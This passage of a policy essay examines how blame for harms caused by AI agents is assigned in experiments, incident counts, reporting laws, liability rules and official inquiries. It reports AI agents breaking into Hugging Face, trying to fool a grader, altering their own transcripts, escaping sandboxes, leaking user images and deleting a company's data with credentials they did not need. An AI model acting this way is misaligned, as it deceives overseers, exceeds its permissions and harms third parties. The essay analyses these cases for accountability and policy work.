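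In these stories, the wording changes along with the facts. When the AI picks the crime, the text uses the phrases "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously". Critics of anthropomorphic framing object to such phrases. Carro and Lagnado could separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts by retelling the second version in the language of logs: the user typed a request, the system generated several plans, and it ran the one that used stolen credentials.

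### Adding a developer, splitting the AI

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado introduced the company that developed the AI. In the version where the AI chooses hacking, experts say that proper testing could have predicted the failure, but the developer had not done enough of it. People rated the developer at 82, which was not significantly different from the AI's rating, even though the developer was furthest from the bank. The AI's rating did not fall significantly, but Brown's fell from 51 to 38, a significant drop, even though the new story added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

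Each party had its own scale, so the scoring did not force that drop. It may mean that adding a second human culprit reduces blame for the first but leaves blame for the machine unchanged. If so, a report on PocketOS that described Anthropic's training choices would reduce blame for the founder rather than for Claude. But Carro and Lagnado compared two separately recruited groups, whose average ages were about 38 and 46, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

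The fifth study comes closest to separating the model from the scaffold. Carro and Lagnado told participants that an AI agent has two components, a language model that interprets instructions and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. The language model turned Brown's request for money into a plan to hack accounts and directed the tool, which then took the credentials and moved the funds. Participants gave the tool 78 points for causation and 79 for blame, and gave the model 69 and 70. Both differences were just statistically significant. When Brown had ordered the hack himself, the two components scored about the same.

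An engineer would probably reverse that order. In the story, the language model produces the plan, and a scaffold that only executes instructions would also have carried out a harmless one. The participants seem to have given the higher rating to the part that handled the money. Carro and Lagnado point out that people also tend to rate the one who acts above the one who gives instructions when both are human. However, the story describes the tool as acting "autonomously", so people may have thought it made some decisions itself. The gap is only nine points, so most participants treated both parts as causes.

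Splitting the AI had a much bigger effect on Brown's causation rating, which halved from 51 to 25. The AI's rating seems to have fallen less than the paper suggests. Carro and Lagnado report a fall from 80 to 69 and describe the second figure as the average of the two parts, but 69 is the language model's score alone, and the average is about 74. As in the fourth study, the comparison is between separate groups with different average ages.

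None of the five studies asked participants to rate the bank's role. In several versions, the AI gets in through flaws in the bank's security, so those flaws are a but-for cause, as the over-powerful token was at PocketOS. It would be useful to know how much participants would have blamed the bank, and whom they would have blamed less as a result.

### Where the AI's share goes in court

A real jury can't assign fault to an AI system, because the system isn't a legal person. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens to the blame that jurors might otherwise have given it. The 199 participants, all in the United States, acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

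The jurors first learned three tests for legal fault: lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability of harm. They then divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user who prompted it and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case.

Jurors assigned some fault to the AI more often when the company had also contributed to the harm. They did so in about 40 per cent of answers on the manuscript case and 37 per cent on the lost data case, but in only 16 per cent on the kidnapping case and 10 per cent on the weight-loss plan case. In the lost data case, which resembles the PocketOS incident, one juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted important files "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company none because it "wasn't directly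 involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

Next, the researchers told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the 100 per cent again among the other three. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Three jurors who had given identical first answers on the manuscript divided the blame differently this time.

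| Share of fault, per cent | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI's 15 points to the company, so none went to the victim or user. Juror B scaled up the other three shares to total 100, so the company's 40 of the remaining 85 points became 47 of 100. The victim and user gained eight points between them, but the three parties' shares kept their original proportions.

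Juror C gave the victim 25 per cent, the user 45 and the company 30, whereas scaling up would have given them about 12, 41 and 47. The company's share was even lower than when the AI also shared the fault. If the loss was $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's own share, the victim would receive $75,000 under Juror C's answer and $90,000 under Juror A's.

How common leakage is depends on whether answers like Juror B's count. If the company ought to take over the AI's entire share of blame, as an employer does for an employee, then answers like B's and C's both count. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI any fault (73 per cent). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up is acceptable, only answers like C's count, and these made up 26 of the 95 for which the calculation is possible (27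 per cent).

The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame to victims and users, because the higher one includes jurors who may only have kept their original proportions. Both figures also exclude everyone who never blamed the AI. Of all 389 valid answers, about 18 per cent leaked by the stricter standard and 7 per cent by the looser one. Every juror heard the instruction about the AI before answering again, so no comparison group simply answered twice, and some of the change may reflect ordinary second thoughts.

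Even 7 per cent would matter to the victims concerned. The user in these cases is often the nearest human, whom Elish and others expect to take blame that belongs elsewhere. Perhaps more surprisingly, victims also took some of the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues mention earlier research in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of people who said they had been injured.

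Jurors' beliefs about whether machines have minds hardly predicted whether they blamed the AI. All the jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure, and the correlations with blame were 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. Joo found a stronger link, but she asked about the particular AI in the story. Petersen and Almor also gave their students a general questionnaire about humanising things, and it didn't help to predict the students' ratings. A person may well believe that chatbots have no feelings and still think that the one in the story should have asked before deleting anything.

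In the last part of the experiment, the jurors learned how their percentages would turn into money. Some were told about a legal rule that changes the award abruptly at a certain threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. These jurors rarely moved their percentages across the threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had heard only about rules without one. Those who crossed it never mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award, and justified this by supposing that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, although nothing in the case description said so. These are only a few people, but they seem to have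 chosen the result first and then found a cause to fit it.

### From blame to demands for regulation

There is little evidence on whether blame changes what people want from governments. The most direct comes from *Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026), an online survey of 705 people about harm that a company causes through AI, such as discrimination. In its account, people's judgments about responsibility, including whether the company was negligent, influence their anger and empathy, which in turn influence how far they forgive the company and how strongly they want regulators to intervene. People could want to repair their relationship with the company and also want tighter control of AI.

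If that is right, shifting blame to the AI could help a company without helping its industry. A reader who blames the agent may forgive the company that ran it and still want stricter rules for agents. Critics of agentive wording worry mostly that readers will excuse the company, but companies that call their own models rogue might want to consider the possibility of stricter rules.

But a survey like this can only show which opinions go together, not which came first. Someone who already wants AI regulated may be quicker to see negligence in a company that uses it. Hou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it is less directly about blame. The alarming articles it used made people less confident that testing can make AI safe. That might lead them to want either stricter tests or a ban, and the experiment didn't measure which.

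Different faults need different rules, so the rules people support should depend on where the fault lies. Researchers could give everyone the same account of the PocketOS deletion but vary what an investigator names as the main cause: the model's decision, the token in the file or the missing delay at Railway. They could then ask who should pay, and whether the law should require tests of models, limits on what agents can access or a waiting period before cloud companies delete data. If people called for tests of models whichever cause they had read about, correcting the cause in a news story would do little to change the rules they support.

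## How attributed causes enter risk estimates, reporting laws and inquiries

On 25 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI knew of about two dozen cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The next day Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. People soon cited both numbers in arguments about how dangerous AI agents are and what governments should do about them, although neither number measures risk.

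### Two dozen or tens of thousands

The smaller figure is an estimate from one person briefed on OpenAI's internal review, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). It was already out of date, because staff kept finding new cases in the logs.

The larger figure comes from unnamed sources in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. They included any episode, in tests or in the real world, in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, even if the step failed. Some of the tests were red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its own model misbehave.

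Several other numbers were in circulation that month, and they counted other things again.

| Figure | What it counts | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| About two dozen | Incidents that OpenAI's review had found by mid-September | Unspecified |
| More than 15 | OpenAI incidents that had become public by 25 September | From spam-like messages to the Hugging Face break-in |
| More than 10 | Websites where OpenAI's agents left unauthorised messages | Closer to spam than to hacking |
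| Dozens | Outside organisations that OpenAI had notified | Possible effects on their sites or services |
| 53 | Images from ChatGPT users that agents had posted online | A leak of private data |
| Tens of thousands | Problematic episodes at several companies, failed attempts included | Mostly none known |

The count of websites comes from Satter and Seetharaman, *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, first uses "dozens" for incidents, but later uses it for third parties that OpenAI had notified. These counts can differ, because an agent that leaves messages on ten sites might cause one incident and ten notifications.

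Nobody has published the number of incidents that did real harm, but it is certainly more than one. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June, and some of the 53 images were still online in late September. Several other incidents that made the news did little or no damage. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, and that the Department of Education found no effect on its website after an apparent attempt to hack it.

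Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, described the Axios count as a "toll", a word normally used for victims, and called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. He noted that most of the incidents had caused no known harm and rightly asked about the others. Nobody could answer that question, so the total by itself is a poor argument for a recall.

A rate is a count divided by the number of times the event could have happened. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour adds up. Her example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. But the task in those tests could not be solved without escaping, so the percentage can't be applied to ordinary work.

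Anthropic's search of its own security tests has a better denominator. It initially found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But one of the incidents covered four runs, so if the other two took one run each, the share of runs affected was twice as high. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an unsolved problem in the field.

Even a careful rate combines several causes. For incidents like Anthropic's, it is roughly a product:

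incidents = runs × share of runs with an opening × share of those in which the model uses it × share of those that nobody stops in time

The operator or infrastructure supplier mostly determines how often a model has an opening. Training and the scaffold affect how often the model uses it, and monitoring affects how often somebody intervenes. Most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may have had no route to the internet. If so, the rate of one in 47,000 runs makes the models look much safer than they would be in a badly isolated test.

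### A hundred incidents, coded two ways

An invented example shows what happens when a database records only one cause. Suppose companies give agents a million tasks in a year, and a hundred of the tasks end with lost data.

- In 60 cases, the model went beyond its instructions and the operator had given it a credential that it did not need. Either mistake alone would have been harmless.
- In 30 cases, the operator told the agent to delete the wrong database.
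- In the other ten, the model had a legitimate power to delete and used it against a clear instruction.

Of the 100 losses in a million tasks, a model's error was a cause of 70 and an operator's error was a cause of 90. These numbers add up to 160 because 60 of the losses needed both errors. An analyst will conclude that models cause 100 losses per million tasks if coders label every loss "AI", and none if they label every loss "human".

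The labels also affect forecasts. The next table shows how many losses the analyst would expect in the following year after various improvements, if the number of tasks stayed the same.

| Improvement | Forecast if all are coded "AI" | Forecast if all are coded "human" | Forecast from the actual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models make half as many errors | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Operators make half as many errors | 100 | 50 | 55 |
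| Both | 50 | 50 | 35 |

An insurer who trusted the "AI" labels would give no discount for tighter permissions, although halving the number of unnecessary credentials would prevent 30 losses. A regulator who trusted the "human" labels would see no point in better training. Both would underestimate the benefit of doing the two together, because a loss that needs two mistakes becomes much rarer when each mistake does. (The figure of 35 assumes that the mistakes occur independently.)

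A change in the total can also mislead. Suppose only one task in a hundred came with an unnecessary credential. The 60 mixed cases then imply that models overstepped about 6,000 times, more than 5,900 of them without harm. If operators carelessly hand out three times as many such credentials, the 60 cases become 180 and the total rises from 100 to 220, with no change in any model. In a database that codes every case as "AI", it would look as if the models had got worse.

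The two newspaper figures differ partly for this reason. A list of damaging incidents leaves out every case in which a model overstepped but was blocked, while the Axios count includes many such cases. The Axios count is therefore better evidence of how models tend to behave, and the smaller figure is closer to a measure of how much damage they have done.

### What the law counts as an incident

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm it causes. The term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An indirect causal link is enough, and the definition applies whether the fault lay in the model or in somebody's settings.

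California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable models), is more specific about causes. Two of the four clauses in its definition of a "critical safety incident" describe something the model does: a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and deception of its developer. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version instead required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

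The Hugging Face break-in shows how much these choices matter.

| Clause | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No; nobody has reported any |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not; Hugging Face stopped the attack, and a site for AI models may not count as critical |
| EU: breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | Uncertain; agents posted 14 users' credentials and copied private code, which may have involved personal data |
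| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Uncertain; it depends on whether copied code and compromised servers count |
| California and New York: access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No |
| California and New York: harm from a catastrophic risk | No; the damage was nowhere near that scale |
| California and New York: loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No; control is debatable, but nobody was hurt |
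| California and New York: deception of the developer | Uncertain |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a similar threshold in OpenAI's rules.

The EU rows are also difficult to apply because the Act's main reporting duty falls on companies that supply high-risk AI systems in the EU, and a laboratory prototype is not on any market. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which might include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

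The deception clause applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

METR's findings bear on the first condition. Many agents aimed to fool the grader, which was arguably one of OpenAI's controls. Some also altered their own transcripts, which are a means of monitoring, though these alterations were only small tests. On the second condition, OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, but not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a model told to hack will naturally try to trick whatever blocks it.

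The third condition turns the newsletters' dispute over "rogue" agents into a legal question for the companies. Somebody who agrees with Cotra that the incident was more than halfway to a takeover would probably find a materially increased risk, while somebody who blames bad management might not.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, judges that the break-in probably falls below the thresholds in the California and New York laws and in a similar Illinois law. The memo is clearly right about three of the California law's four clauses. The fourth is a closer call, and it depends on attributing part of the incident to the model. If agents had reached Hugging Face through a misconfigured network and done the same damage without deceiving anyone, that clause could not apply. New York's Act did not cover the break-in in any case, because it takes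 effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who reports, and what they must write about the cause

California and New York require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report incidents. The requirement covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but not PocketOS or Railway, which left openings that an agent used, or Irregular, which built the tests from which Claude reached real companies. Members of the public may also send in reports, which could be useful because outside researchers have uncovered many of OpenAI's incidents.

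| | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 days |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | – | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

New York's reporting deadline looks much the strictest, but developers have some influence over when it starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the governor agreed the 72 hours would run from when the developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI first investigates an incident, including its root cause, and then analyses whether the law requires a report.

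An investigation can easily take longer than the 15-day deadline. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were behind the break-in. By 4 August, fifteen days later, METR and Redwood had been under agreement for only six days and had not yet published anything about deception. OpenAI's first public statement was headed "Security". According to Mills, the company has since acknowledged that it initially saw the break-in mainly as a cybersecurity breach and only later as part of a pattern of misaligned behaviour. A developer that honestly believes on day 15 that it has a security problem has little reason to consult a clause about deceptive models.

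New York requires little information about causes in its incident reports. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. If an incident qualified because a model had deceived the company or escaped its control, the company would have to say so under "reasons". Nothing on the list requires it to mention an alert that staff had seen and set aside. The European Commission's draft form for EU reports includes questions about the likely cause.

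California exempts these reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so researchers will not be able to use reports filed there to correct their databases. Officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. If OpenAI did file a report on Hugging Face, the public would not necessarily know.

Another California rule may be more relevant to the July incident. Every three months, developers must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The research model was in internal use, so an assessment could have covered it before anything went wrong. But the assessments are about catastrophic risks, and a message board in a package store might not have seemed like one.

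Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's other incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. On 16 September the company adopted a framework under which it promises to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". It disclosed six incidents that day, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A month later it disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of these "critical" and took months to discover and disclose them.

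Victims may also learn of an incident late. Albanese complained that OpenAI had found the Australian intrusion in August but disclosed it only on 10 September, in an email to a general government inbox.

### Dividing the bill

Liability rules work differently, because a court has to turn the causes it finds into amounts owed. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the developer and 40 per cent to the operator, which has gone bankrupt. Under proportionate liability each owes only its own share, so the victim gets $60,000. Under joint and several liability the victim can collect the whole $100,000 from the developer.

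The liability rule determines how much a misattribution costs the victim. If the court wrongly shifts 20 percentage points of fault from the developer to the bankrupt operator, the victim loses another $20,000 under proportionate liability but nothing more under joint liability.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's AI Act. It requires courts to allocate relative fault between developers and deployers in discrimination claims over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. In a case about a hiring tool, for example, a court would have to decide whether the tool was biased when the employer bought it or whether the employer misused it. The law does not cover incidents such as a deleted database or a hacked website.

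Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, by contrast, propose joint liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, partly because their mock jurors sometimes shifted the AI's share of the blame to the victim. Joint liability would not solve that problem, since a victim's own share of the blame can still reduce the award. It would protect victims when jurors wrongly divide fault among the defendants.

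The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to imposing joint liability in all cases. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026, and software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. When technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it if it seems likely.

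If a defective model makes a larger product defective, the model's maker and the product's maker can each owe the victim the full amount, and can divide it between themselves afterwards. Neither can reduce what it owes the victim on the grounds that a third party, such as a cloud company, also contributed. The victim therefore does not need to know whether the model or the scaffold failed, which helps a victim who has no access to the logs.

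These rules would still not have helped PocketOS or Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A company in their position has to rely on its contracts or prove negligence.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) summarises existing law as product liability for developers, negligence for organisations that deploy AI, and contributory negligence for users. This is a reasonable first guide, but contributory negligence reduces the claim of the person suing, so it fits Crane if he sues Railway. If a car rental firm sues PocketOS over lost bookings, PocketOS is an ordinary defendant and the question is whether it was careless.

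### The inquiries

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list seven official inquiries concerning the Hugging Face incident. The announcements of these inquiries describe the problem differently, and that description affects what an investigator then asks.

| Inquiry | How it approaches the incident |
|---|---|
| A Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | OpenAI's hacking, and the existential risk of AI products |
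| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An investigation that takes in Anthropic as well as OpenAI |
| Coalition of state attorneys general | A letter about federal regulation of AI |
| Attorney general of California | An investigative subpoena, within an investigation already under way |
| Attorneys general of Alabama and Montana | Separate investigations of a data breach |
| Attorney general of Florida | A request that a court issue a temporary injunction |

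Investigators of a data breach normally ask whose data got out, how the company had protected it and how soon it told the people affected. They can find a company at fault without deciding whether a model was misaligned. OpenAI's technical report states that the break-in had no impact on its own customers' data, so an inquiry into that incident would mostly concern Hugging Face's users. The 53 leaked images give a state a more direct interest in OpenAI's users.

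The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what staff knew in June. A Senate subcommittee cannot fine anyone, but it can ask about matters that no existing law covers, such as what a company rewards in training.

Covino and colleagues have drafted questions for Congress to put to AI companies. Congress would ask OpenAI how often its models try to get around containment in tests, including tests unrelated to hacking. It would ask every frontier company how many times in the past year an internal agent had crossed an authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. The answers would be far more useful than the totals in the press, especially if companies also gave the number of runs. Congress would also ask whether OpenAI had rules for escalating an incident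 and followed them, which bears directly on the decision of 27 June.

None of the questions is about what the models had been rewarded for. In its August account, OpenAI suspects that rewarding similar behaviour contributed to the attack, so a question about rewards would be an obvious addition. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues want investigators to start from management's decisions, and one of those decisions was what to reward.

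Legal risk can also influence which causes a company looks for. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators of the break-in from examining other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Two people familiar with the later review told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was unusually compartmentalised and that lawyers had shaped it. If they are right, the inquiries will need OpenAI's original records as well as its conclusions.

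### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy that addresses it | Remedy that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating or endless persistence | Different rewards; practice at reporting an impossible task | A patch for the flaw the agents used |
| The agent had access it did not need | Narrower credentials; approval for destructive commands | A newer model with the same credentials |
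| A service executes irreversible commands at once | A period in which customers can undo them | A better system prompt |
| A test is open to the internet | A duty to check isolation before each run | A rule against deceptive models |
| Staff see an alert and let the work continue | Authority to stop a run, and records of who decided | More alerts |
| A target record is out of date | Fresh checks, and time to make them | A more accurate targeting model |

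Liability is missing from the table because it only gives someone a reason to repair a part. It works best when whoever is liable can make the repair. If a court made Anthropic alone pay for the PocketOS deletion, Railway would have no financial reason to add a delay. If it made PocketOS alone pay, Anthropic would have little reason to train Claude to leave other people's keys alone.

In July, for example, OpenAI put too much of the blame on infrastructure, and agents got out again within hours of the restart that followed its repairs. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough as models improve, and that companies have to fix their training, though he added that nobody knows how. The repeat escape supports his first point. But until somebody does know how, a company that neglects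 its sandbox because it considers training the "real" problem will have neither a secure sandbox nor a fix for its training.

The opposite error, blaming only the model, is hard to document because firms seldom announce the decisions that would reveal it. A firm would make this error if it read about PocketOS and switched to another model but left a token with unrestricted access in its files. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit in which the error may have happened on a larger scale. Families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients while knowing that it had a 90 per cent error rate, and of counting on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. The company replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If the families are right, a more accurate algorithm would help, but blaming the algorithm alone would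 overlook the people who kept using it.

Killoran and Park suggest that institutions should treat public anger at AI as a signal of what failed. Complaints such as "I don't know how it works" would point to a lack of transparency, and "I couldn't change what it decided" to a lack of human control. This seems promising where people complain about their own experience, because patients and employees often know whether anyone listened to them. It is much less promising for PocketOS or Minab, where the public's idea of what failed came from headlines.

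Attribution has had some documented effects on policy. After the break-in, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by Mowshowitz). OpenAI had come to blame the model in part, and the pause was a remedy aimed at it. In late September, after the reports about government websites, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it had additional safeguards and improvements in alignment.

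Governments did less. Marcus wanted a recall, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He did agree with President Xi to share information about AI dangers.

The reporting laws predate these incidents. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That was four weeks before the PocketOS deletion and four months before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. California's and the EU's laws are older. Legislators wrote the clauses on loss of control and deception with predicted incidents in mind, and most of those clauses do not fit the break-in.

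Everything beyond that is conjecture for now. Covino and colleagues want a standard procedure for reporting incidents with internal models, which would have covered July's, but if it required only a summary, reports would again leave out the causes. There is also no proof that headlines about rogue agents make legislators favour tests of models over security duties for operators. The seven inquiries may provide some evidence once their recommendations can be compared, because investigators in Alabama and Montana started from a data breach and Hawley's subcommittee started from existential risk.
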